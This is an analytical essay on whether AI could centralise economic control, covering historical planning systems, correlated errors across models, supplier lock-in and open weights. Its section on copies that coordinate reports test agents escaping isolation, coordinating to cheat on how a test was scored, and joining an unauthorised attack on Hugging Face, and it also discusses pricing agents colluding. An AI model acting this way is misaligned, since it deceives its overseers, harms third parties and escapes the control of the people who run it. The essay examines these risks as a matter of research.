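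An unusual idea is more likely to be tried when more people can independently decide to fund it. Suppose a new kind of pump seal sounds so odd that any one investor has a 20 per cent chance of backing it. If a single head office decides, the seal has a 20 per cent chance of a trial. With ten investors who decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A bad idea that sounds equally odd is also more likely to be funded, so having many independent investors wastes more money on failures. The waste is worth accepting when one success pays for many failed seals, but much less so when a single failure could kill people. If all ten investors take the advice of one AI model, the chance could fall back towards 20 per cent.

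Frey argued that making language models larger was not enough, citing scores of about 5 per cent on ARC, a reasoning test on which later models have done far better. The historical argument does not depend on those scores, but it is a stronger argument against a single owner than against big firms. It rests on the value of many independent attempts, and a few large rivals can provide some of those.

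### Does AI cut costs more inside firms or between them?

Suppose a pump company can make a year's supply of shafts for $50,000 and a specialist can make them for $47,000. Organising the work in-house costs $10,000, and finding, contracting with and checking the specialist costs $14,000. The table shows the total of production and coordination costs under different assumptions about AI.

| Effect of AI on coordination costs | Total cost of making shafts | Total cost of buying them | Cheaper choice |
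|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | $60,000 | $61,000 | Make |
| Halves both | $55,000 | $54,000 | Buy |
| Cuts in-house costs by 80 per cent and market costs by half | $52,000 | $54,000 | Make |
| Cuts in-house costs by half and market costs by 80 per cent | $55,000 | $49,800 | Buy |

The second row shows that even equal cuts in coordination costs can move work. When coordination is cheap either way, the choice depends more on who can make the shafts most cheaply, which here is the specialist. If a merged company could make them more cheaply than separate ones, equal cuts could instead encourage a merger.

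It is hard to guess whether AI will cut the costs of trading in markets by more than the costs of coordinating work inside firms. Dealing with strangers still takes a lot of human labour, so AI could save a lot there. But some market costs exist because buyers and sellers want different things, and if both have capable agents, part of the savings may be lost as the agents bargain harder and hide prices better. Copies of an AI that work for one owner would have less reason to outwit each other, if they really share the owner's aims.

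Production costs aside, firms should grow where AI cuts the cost of organising work internally more than the cost of buying it from outside suppliers, and shrink where the opposite is true. One company could do both at once, such as by buying another foundry while outsourcing its accounting.

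## How have attempts to run many workplaces from one centre fared?

Governments and companies tried to direct many workplaces by computer long before AI agents existed. The table compares two government projects, in Chile and the Soviet Union, with two American retail chains.

| Case | Data sent to the centre | Decisions at the centre | Left to the workplace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Cybersyn, Chile, 1971–1973 | Production figures from state-run industries | Which industries needed help; where to send trucks and fuel during strikes | Daily running of the factories | Helped the government survive a strike; ended with the coup |
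| OGAS, Soviet Union, 1960s design | Planned: figures from about 20,000 sites | Planned: the national economic plan | Planned: supplying data and carrying out the plan | Some plants got computers, but nobody built the network |
| Mrs. Fields Cookies, 1980s | Each store's sales through the day | What to bake and when, staffing, free samples | Baking and serving | Hundreds of stores, then heavy debts |
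| Walmart, from 1987 | Sales of each item in each store | What each store stocked, and how much | Running the store; suppliers did much of the restocking | Stores from coast to coast worked much like one warehouse |

### Chile's telex network

By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had taken over all of Chile's major mining firms and 68 of its most important industries. To help manage them, the state development agency brought in Stafford Beer, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. Beer was a British specialist in management cybernetics, which applies ideas about control and communication in machines and living things to running firms. He had long looked for ways to keep a firm stable without taking away the autonomy of its parts.

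Under Beer's design, factories would send daily production figures to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages over long distances. The state had 400 unused telex machines in storage, but could spare time on only one mainframe computer. Software would compare each figure with its normal range and estimate whether an unusual one was a blip or the start of a trend. If a pump factory's output fell from 200 a day to 150, for instance, officials would want to know whether a few welders had flu or the factory was running out of steel. The software would pick out the cases that needed attention, and officials would decide what to do.

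Much of this was still unfinished in late 1972. Analysts had to study every nationalised enterprise to choose what to measure and what range counted as normal. Beer wanted workers to model their own factories because they knew the plants best, which was one way to get Hayek's local knowledge to the centre. Allende's opponents called the system a new form of surveillance.

The telex network had its main test in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used it to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, raw materials and trucks where they were most needed. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. The episode is good evidence for the value of fast communication between people, but we can learn little from it about the forecasting software.

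During a second strike in August 1973, officials again knew which trucks were available, but opponents of the government were attacking the trucks that kept running. Fernando Flores, the engineer who had invited Beer to Chile, had already concluded that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September, and the project ended with his government. Cybersyn's technical limits included a shortage of computing time and unfinished factory models, and it never ran long enough in normal conditions to show whether it could manage an industry.

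### The Soviet network that nobody built

The Soviet state already owned the plants and set their targets, but errors in its calculations caused shortages that spread through the economy and carried over from year to year. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) reports that about 3 million officials were trying to keep track of the economy by 1960, and that by one forecast, planning would need the equivalent of the entire working population within 20 years. The mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System, in which some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites would send data through hundreds of regional centres to a hub in Moscow. The network would take 30 years to build and need about 300,000 operators. It met political resistance from inside the government.

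The technical obstacles were serious. A census in January 1970 found only 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, against 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). OGAS called for nearly four times the Soviet total at production sites alone, though some sites might have needed only simple terminals. Reynolds also doubts that early mainframes could have processed so much data. But a 30-year programme left time for computers to improve, and the plan failed for other reasons.

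When Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo in 1970, the two leaders who had promised their support, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through an alternative that put computers in key plants without linking them, so the part of the plan that would have strengthened the centre did not go ahead. Drawing on *How Not to Network a Nation*, by the historian Benjamin Peters, Reynolds argues that ministries had resisted OGAS for years because they drew power and privileges from the wasteful system it would replace. Local centres and industries did get some benefit from computer models, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book.

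Glushkov met similar resistance to a more modest plan. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, dictated in January 1982, he described a standard management system his institute had designed for factories. Designing one system for many plants took 25 to 30 times as much initial work as designing it for one. The institute then obtained orders for 600 systems under construction in nine ministries to follow the standard. Ministries that already had their own software mostly kept using it and adopted the new system only formally. Only one ministry, which had started later than the others, adopted it thoroughly, at 50 or more large plants.

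Glushkov was not a neutral witness, but his account shows that two of the four layers, ownership and direction, can differ widely in how concentrated they are. The state owned every plant, but direction was split among ministries with interests of their own, which is a principal-agent problem on a national scale. Loyal AI copies of the kind Dai imagines would have no ministries to defend, but the officials who do would still need to agree to let the copies in.

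Glushkov also ran his own institute on something close to Hayek's principle. He put one deputy in charge of allocating flats and refused to hear appeals, reasoning that the deputy had spent an hour and a half on a question that he himself would decide after five minutes. This worked with one layer of deputies below him but less well with more layers, because the deputies tried to decide everything themselves.

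### Baking by computer

A retail chain has an easier task, because head office owns the stores and can tell their managers to follow the software. Debbi Fields opened her first cookie shop in 1977 and at first did not want a second, because she could not be in both to check the quality. In Perishable Pundit's *Pundit's Pulse Of The Industry*, her husband Randy, who had a background in AI and computer science, described his solution as a "human Xerox machine". The method was to find out what the best manager does, turn it into rules and install them in every store. Patel's idea of copying a good chief executive is a far more ambitious version of the same method.

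By 1986 Mrs. Fields owned all 350 of its stores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Its software told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Debbi Fields as saying that the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

A patent by Randy Fields and three colleagues explains how software of this kind can work. In *Business demand projection system and method* (1995), the computer stores sales for each quarter of an hour and keeps separate sales patterns for different kinds of day, such as ordinary Tuesdays and public holidays. Each pattern gives the share of the day's sales to expect in each interval. If a store expects to sell 400 cookies, and 5 per cent of sales usually come between noon and 12.15, it plans 20 for that quarter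 of an hour. When sales differ from the forecast, the software revises the rest of the day. It also updates the pattern with the latest results:

new share = w × latest share + (1 − w) × old share.

The weight w determines how quickly the software updates its estimates. If w is 0.25 and the lunchtime interval brings in 9 per cent of the day's sales instead of the expected 5, the software raises its estimate to 6 per cent. With a higher weight, it would respond faster to a real change in customers' habits, but it would also respond more to a one-off event such as a coach party's visit.

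By 1993 the company had 780 stores and 27 baked products. If every store had used this method for every product over a 12-hour day, the software would have made about a million forecasts a day. These decisions were unusually easy to centralise, because the number of brownies one store bakes hardly affects what another should bake. In the terms of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the coordination gain was close to 1, and the benefit came from copying one good manager's rules. Allocating scarce bearings among 100 pump factories from one centre would be harder, because each bearing sent to one factory would be unavailable to the others.

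People, not the software, made the decisions that hurt the company most. In the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*, Debbi Fields blamed stores that the company had opened, on the advice of property scouts, where there were too few customers. Analysts thought it had also expanded into Europe without enough managers to oversee the new stores. Heavily in debt, it agreed to give its lenders nearly 80 per cent of the company.

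By then 380 of the 780 stores were franchises, and by 2004 the successor company was selling cookies and other food through 2,933 franchisees, according to Deseret News' *Retirement sweet for Mrs. Fields*. Franchising mainly changes who owns the stores. Head office can still keep some control through a contract that requires franchisees to follow its recipes and schedules.

### Walmart's shelves

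From 1987, Walmart linked every store by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see sales of each item as they happened. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, a system called Retail Link was generating restocking orders for each store by 1991, and managers at headquarters decided which items each store would carry and in what quantities. Analysts in Bentonville could now look up surplus stock, which Hayek had given as an example of local knowledge.

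Walmart's suppliers also do some of the calculating. Randy Fields, whose company now sells forecasting software to supermarkets, says that Walmart gives suppliers its sales and stock data and makes them responsible for keeping the stores supplied. Most suppliers have teams who study the data, and Walmart does not mind how they do it. A mustard maker's staff, for example, might work out how many jars a store in Ohio needs next week. Headquarters decides what the store sells and who is to blame for an empty shelf, but many independent firms do the forecasting.

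Fields also gives a reason to take forecasting away from store staff. Stores that throw away a lot of food also tend to run out often, because both problems come from ordering on poor information. Better data at the centre could reduce both. His claim that every customer has become more profitable is best read as advertising. He does not think everything should move to headquarters. In a bakery or produce department, he says, head office might determine 80 per cent and the local manager 20 per cent, or the other way round.

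### Has software concentrated whole industries?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see these chains as early examples of a wider shift. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the sector's sales in the 1970s and more than 40 per cent by 2025. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Concentration has risen less across the private sector as a whole, where the share of an industry's four largest firms has grown by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

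Some research finds that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than headcount, and that large software investments predict later gains in market share. We would expect this if firms could use software to copy a good way of working to new sites at little cost. But successful firms may also have more money to spend on technology.

National concentration can rise without customers losing any choice. Suppose 100 towns each have one hardware shop, with equal sales and different owners. Any four owners together have 4 per cent of national sales. If four chains then buy 25 shops each, they have 100 per cent of national sales, yet every town still has one hardware shop. Smith and Ocampo (2025), whom Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, found that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas.

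Takeovers are another possible explanation for rising concentration. When private-equity firms buy a company, they often merge it into one they already own. Such "add-on" deals made up 43 per cent of buyouts in 2002 and almost 72 per cent in 2020. A fund that buys 30 car washes raises concentration even if it never coordinates them. Lenient merger enforcement would make such purchases easier.

These explanations overlap, because software may have made it practical to run stores in 50 states or absorb 30 car washes. But market shares measure ownership and are a poor guide to who makes decisions. The American companies that adopted team-planning software in the 2010s grew, but their job advertisements suggest that ordinary staff got more say. To show that decisions have moved to headquarters, researchers would have to look inside firms, as accounts of Mrs. Fields and Walmart do. Brynjolfsson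 and Hitzig themselves warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also cite evidence that small companies have done better after recessions, when quick local reactions may matter more.

### Buying the factories first

An investor who wanted to run many factories with the same AI could start by buying them. In March 2026, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and introduce AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026). At an average price of $500 million, the fund could buy 200 companies. Only one private fund, SoftBank's Vision Fund, had raised that much before, according to Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI*.

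Axios linked the fund to Project Prometheus, an AI company that Bezos runs with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reports that by June the company had dropped "Project" from its name and raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. It then had about 150 employees and wanted to build an "artificial general engineer" that would speed up design and prototyping. Bezos gave the example of a customer who wants the same jet engine with 10 per cent more thrust and might have to wait ten years for it. He hopes to make such work at least ten times faster.

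Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the $100 billion plan and gave no date for a first product. They would not explain how they were training their AI, but acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to learn from. The reported plan would help by giving Prometheus data from the companies the fund bought, and those companies could presumably get its AI in return.

If the fund went ahead, it would concentrate ownership. It might also concentrate the supply of AI, but in March it was still unclear whether Prometheus would sell to the fund's companies, let alone be their only supplier. Neither would necessarily put the factories under central direction. Axios reported that Prometheus was not about automating factories, although Bezos accepts that engineers could use it to design them. A pump maker could use such a tool to redesign a housing in a week and still decide for itself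 how many to cast. The risk of centralisation is that once one fund owned 200 manufacturers and had their data, it could put a common scheduling system into all of them without asking 200 separate owners.

### From an automated floor to an automated economy

China already has "dark factories", where machines do most of the work on the factory floor. But people can still manage such a factory, and it need not be connected to any other.

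Letting AI make all the decisions has been difficult even at one small business. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend put a language model in charge of every key decision at a small shop. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they could do now.

None of the cases here combined wide coverage with detailed control. Cybersyn covered Chile's state-run industries but mostly flagged where officials should look. OGAS, meant to cover the whole Soviet economy, was never built. Mrs. Fields' software directed daily production in hundreds of bakeries, but these were very similar and barely affected one another. As of June 2026, Prometheus was building tools for engineers, and any plan to own factories was unconfirmed.

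Walmart comes closest in how much it has coordinated, but it buys most of what it sells from firms that plan their own production. To run even mustard production as an orchestrating system would, Walmart would have to tell the mustard maker when to start its machines, the glassworks how many jars to make and the farmer how much mustard to plant.

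## Are firms independent if they buy from the same few AI suppliers?

An AI supplier can change what many companies do without giving them orders. Suppose 100 separately owned pump factories each direct their own work but rent AI from the same few developers. Formally, only the AI supply is concentrated. The factories could still behave like one system if their models make the same mistakes, if a supplier changes or withdraws a model that many of them use, or if copies of a model start to coordinate with each other.

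Firms have few AI suppliers to choose from. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which developers rent out but don't let anyone download. If the four split the 100 factories evenly, each would supply 25.

### How 100 factories could fail together

Suppose again that each factory's AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, this time in a way that stops production. On average, one factory a year fails, whoever supplies the AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k factories fail is

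C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k factories from 100. Adding up the results from k = 10 to k = 100 gives a chance of about one in 13 million that ten or more fail in the same year. If all 100 factories depend on one model that fails completely, the chance is 1 per cent.

| How the factories get their AI | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
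|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 1 in 13 million | Effectively zero |
| Four independent models, 25 factories each | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One model | 1% | 1% |

With four models, a failure that stops ten or more factories is about four times as likely as with one, because any of the four can cause it, but it would usually stop only 25. A country that could import a quarter of its pumps but not all would be much safer with four models, as long as the models fail independently.

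Even a small shared risk removes most of the protection that separate AI systems provide. Suppose each factory has its own system and a 1 per cent risk of failure, but a twentieth of that risk comes from a fault shared by all the systems. The chance that every factory stops is then one in 2,000. That is more than 6,000 times the chance that ten or more would fail if the systems were fully independent.

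### Do different models make different mistakes?

One way to find out is to give many models the same multiple-choice questions and count how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two sets of results. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. The models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong answers, and the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

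Buying from different AI developers may not make firms much more independent. After allowing for accuracy and some other features, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. So if every factory manager buys one of the best models available, the factories' mistakes may be more alike than if some managers bought less accurate models.

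Most of those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern in a legal test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user who doesn't know the law can't reliably tell which one.

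*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data, so the exact figures are doubtful. If models from several suppliers all overestimate next year's demand for pumps, 100 factories that rely on them could expand at once, and half of those factories could find no customers.

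Similar judgements can also shut other businesses out. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each employer instead ranked them with a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a small foundry could be shut out in the same way if every factory's purchasing system undervalued it for the same bad reason.

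How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard and the models err independently, both will be wrong on 1 per cent. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model misses a fifth of the rest, both will be wrong on 2 per cent, even though neither influences the other. Flaws in the test can also cause agreement, and they caused some of it in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

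A waterworks waiting for pumps goes without them whether the factories failed because their AI models had similar training or because the problem was hard, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Changing suppliers can help with a fault in one company's training, but not with a problem that every available model gets wrong.

### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can also fail together without sharing a model or making the same mistake. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling a large number of stock-index futures for one investment firm. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the futures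 and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and caused the first program to sell faster.

Purchasing systems could produce a similar loop. If every factory's system orders extra bearings when deliveries slow down, the extra orders will slow deliveries further, which could trigger still more orders. This could happen even if the systems ran on 100 different models.

The Flash Crash is a limited precedent for industry, however. It involved no common AI supplier, and the programs were much simpler than AI agents. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. A run on bearings would develop over days or weeks, giving people more time to notice it, but cancelling an order would not restore steel that a mill has already cut. There may also be no single exchange that handles all the orders and could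 pause them.

### Access, prices and updates

A factory that rents a closed model doesn't have its own copy, so the supplier can update the model, retire it, charge more for it or refuse to serve a customer. A supplier trying to seize power could exploit this, but a routine update could also accidentally change how a whole industry operates.

Suppose 100 factories each use 200 bearings a day, and their purchasing systems, all copies of the same AI model, keep ten days' supply in stock. An update makes the model slightly more cautious, and all 100 copies raise their stock to 12 days' supply. That morning they order 40,000 extra bearings, twice what the industry uses in a day, although the factories' instructions haven't changed and nobody at the AI supplier intended the extra orders.

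A supplier's control over its prices depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. Suppose a factory pays $10,000 a year for its purchasing system and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price, but connecting the new system would cost $60,000. An owner who plans five years ahead will stay unless the current supplier raises its annual price by more than $12,000. The supplier could therefore more than double its price without losing the customer, despite the competition.

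In 2026 a dispute over a supplier's control of its AI models reached the American courts. Anthropic's contracts barred the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop these terms, the department excluded Claude from its supply chain. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The judges found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent other tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain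 risk*.

The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority decided that neither word requires a bad motive, so a supplier's actions can make it a security risk whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge thought that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. CCIA fears that ordinary licence terms could now expose a contractor to exclusion. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

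By contrast, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) had found in August that a parallel designation under another law was illegal. It treated as undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The government's special version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or use that safeguard to intervene. The limits on military use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

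A pump factory would probably rent the ordinary commercial version, over which Anthropic has more control. Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene while it is happening. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used this version in 2025, and Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The courts disagreed about the law, but the facts in both cases suggest that a supplier's influence depends heavily on where the model runs and who can change it.

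The dispute also suggests some limits to a supplier's power. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. A customer with less money and no rival offers would be in a weaker position. A government can also cut customers off from a supplier. The government's original order barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. If the courts had allowed that, a pump maker with one navy contract might have had to replace the AI in its whole factory, even if neither it nor Anthropic wanted to end the arrangement.

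### When copies coordinate

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes the incident. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

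The agents developed a rough division of labour. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work again. Some agents risked ruining their own results to get information for the group. They recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. Separate instances had formed something like an orchestrating system, although nobody had designed one and OpenAI had tried to keep the instances apart.

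Rival factories' agents would be in a different position from the agents in the July incident, which all came from one developer, took part in the same evaluation and shared some infrastructure. Many of those agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so one method of cheating could have helped all of them. Even so, most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part in the discussion. If two factories both needed the last crate of bearings, their agents would have conflicting goals.

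Less reassuringly, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Agents that buy and sell for factories also wouldn't have to discover a hidden channel, because they need to exchange messages to do their jobs. The incident is therefore strong evidence that one developer's agents can coordinate against instructions, but only weak evidence about what they would do for competing owners. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. That makes it harder to blame one company's training, but it doesn't show that different companies' agents would work together.

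Copies of one model might even coordinate without exchanging messages. Hadfield and Koh discuss game theory in which programs can read each other's code before they act. Two such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose two firms' purchasing systems are bidding for the same bearings. Each system can win more bearings by bidding high, but both firms would pay less if both systems bid low. If each system can detect that the other is a copy and will probably bid the same way, both might bid low. Whether commercial agents would do this reliably is an open question.

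Pricing agents can collude even when they are independent. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) in which independent agents that competed repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from Germany's petrol stations after pricing software arrived there in 2017.

In a simple example, two pump makers each have costs of $90 a pump and together serve 100 customers a day. The customers all buy from the cheaper maker, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

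| Prices | First maker's daily profit | Second maker's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $100 | $500 | $500 |
| First charges $97, second charges $100 | $700 | $0 |
| Both charge $97 | $350 | $350 |

If the first maker's software cuts its price, the maker earns an extra $200 on the first day. If the second maker's software matches the cut the next morning, the first maker then earns $150 a day less than before the cut, and by the third day it is worse off overall. Software that has learned this will leave the price at $100. This can happen without any agreement between the two programs, and without either owner knowing why the price is high.

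Researchers disagree about how much of the collusion comes from this sort of retaliation. Hadfield and Koh describe another explanation, that the programs don't experiment enough. A program may try a lower price, earn little that day by chance, and never try it again. In some experiments, forcing programs to explore more brought prices closer to the competitive level. That would help with simple learning programs, but it might not work on an agent that understands the market well enough to predict the retaliation.

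The factories in this example are separately owned and run, yet their customers pay the price that a single owner might charge. Collusion alone would not let anyone tell both factories what to produce, but it is a reason not to assume that firms compete just because there are several of them.

A shared bias could also distort the information in prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that purchasing agents' mistakes can cancel out in a large market if the mistakes are independent and not biased in one direction. If 50 agents overvalue bronze and 50 undervalue it, its price may hardly move, but if all 100 are copies of one model that overvalues it, the price will rise as though bronze had become scarce. Other buyers will then economise on a metal that is plentiful, which is the opposite of what Hayek wanted prices to do.

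### Would more suppliers make the factories independent?

A factory could use several models and follow the majority. Engineers have long tried this with ordinary software by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem.

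AI makes it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, but the versions' failures are still correlated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) tested programs that 12 models had written for 224 problems in five programming languages. Taking the majority answer from three or five versions gave only 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement in reliability that independent versions would have brought. When all the versions came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent.

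If a single program failed in 10 per cent of cases, a majority vote among three independent programs would fail in 2.8 per cent. If voting achieved only 43 per cent of that improvement, the failure rate would be 6.9 per cent, and with less than 30 per cent of it, the rate would stay above 7.8 per cent. Using different models is clearly better than asking the same one three times, but the factory has to pay for three systems to remove less than a third of its failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also found the same few kinds of bug in supposedly different programs, though voting still brought practical gains. In the Colombian legal test, by contrast, the vote was worse than the best model alone.

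Buyers may be able to reduce shared errors by combining models that are unlike each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Pairs that were less alike by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten other sets of tests, although the link was modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to be unlike each other gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou didn't test agents that use tools, which a factory would need.

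The industry could also diversify if different factories chose different models, so that no factory had to pay for two. But no single manager has much reason to choose the less popular model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off. Suppose the best model has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and the second best has a 1.5 per cent chance. Every manager picks the best, so there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 factories stop. If half of them used the other model and the two failed independently, the chance of a total stoppage would be only 0.015 per cent. But the average number of factory stoppages would rise from 1 to 1.25 a year, and the managers who gave up the best model would bear the extra risk. Somebody else, such as a regulator or a large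 customer, would have to pay for the diversity.

### Portability and open weights

Portability, the ability to move easily to another supplier's model, helps mainly with access and prices. If common standards cut the cost of switching from $60,000 to $6,000, the supplier in the earlier example could raise its price by only about $1,200 a year before the owner left. The factory has to keep its own records and instructions in a form that another model can use, and test the replacement regularly, since an untested one may not work. Switching also requires the other suppliers to have spare capacity. If one of four equal suppliers failed and its 25 factories all switched at once, each of the remaining three would need to handle a third more work. Portability also doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed.

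An open-weight model makes a factory less dependent on its supplier, because the factory can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw or change that copy. The factory has to pay for the computers and for people to look after them, and it usually gets a somewhat weaker model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. A model that is eight months old might be perfectly adequate for scheduling pump production, but the delay could be expensive where rivals gain a lot from each improvement.

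Factories that use open-weight models can still make the same mistakes. Interconnects reports that use of open models is also highly concentrated, even though many are available. If 100 factories download the same model, nobody can switch off every copy, but all 100 can misread the same invoice.

Open-weight models also carry a risk of misuse. A supplier of a closed model can watch for attacks and close an account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that criminals have downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which an open-weight model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Open-weight models can therefore make a factory's software easier to attack, even as they free the factory from its supplier's control.

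Dependence on a supplier has one safety advantage, since the supplier can correct many copies of a model quickly. If a rented model misjudges the wear on bearings, its developer can fix it for every customer in a day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, and some factories will keep running the old one for years because it has not failed yet.

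## Could fast growth turn many competitors into one?

Factories that rent the same AI can behave alike and still have separate owners. Unequal growth could concentrate ownership itself. If one producer grew much faster than its rivals for long enough, it would own most of the industry without buying any of them. Manufacturers today rarely grow that fast, and their rivals usually have time to respond. This might change in an industrial explosion, a period of very rapid growth in physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories.

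### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) At first, AI directs human workers. A pump assembler might wear a camera so that an AI can point out a badly seated gasket and suggest a quicker order of work. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at planning and giving instructions. Later, robots replace the workers. A set of factories could together make all the parts for another set, though no single robot would copy itself. Eventually, very small machines would do the building, because small things, such as bacteria, tend to reproduce faster than large ones.

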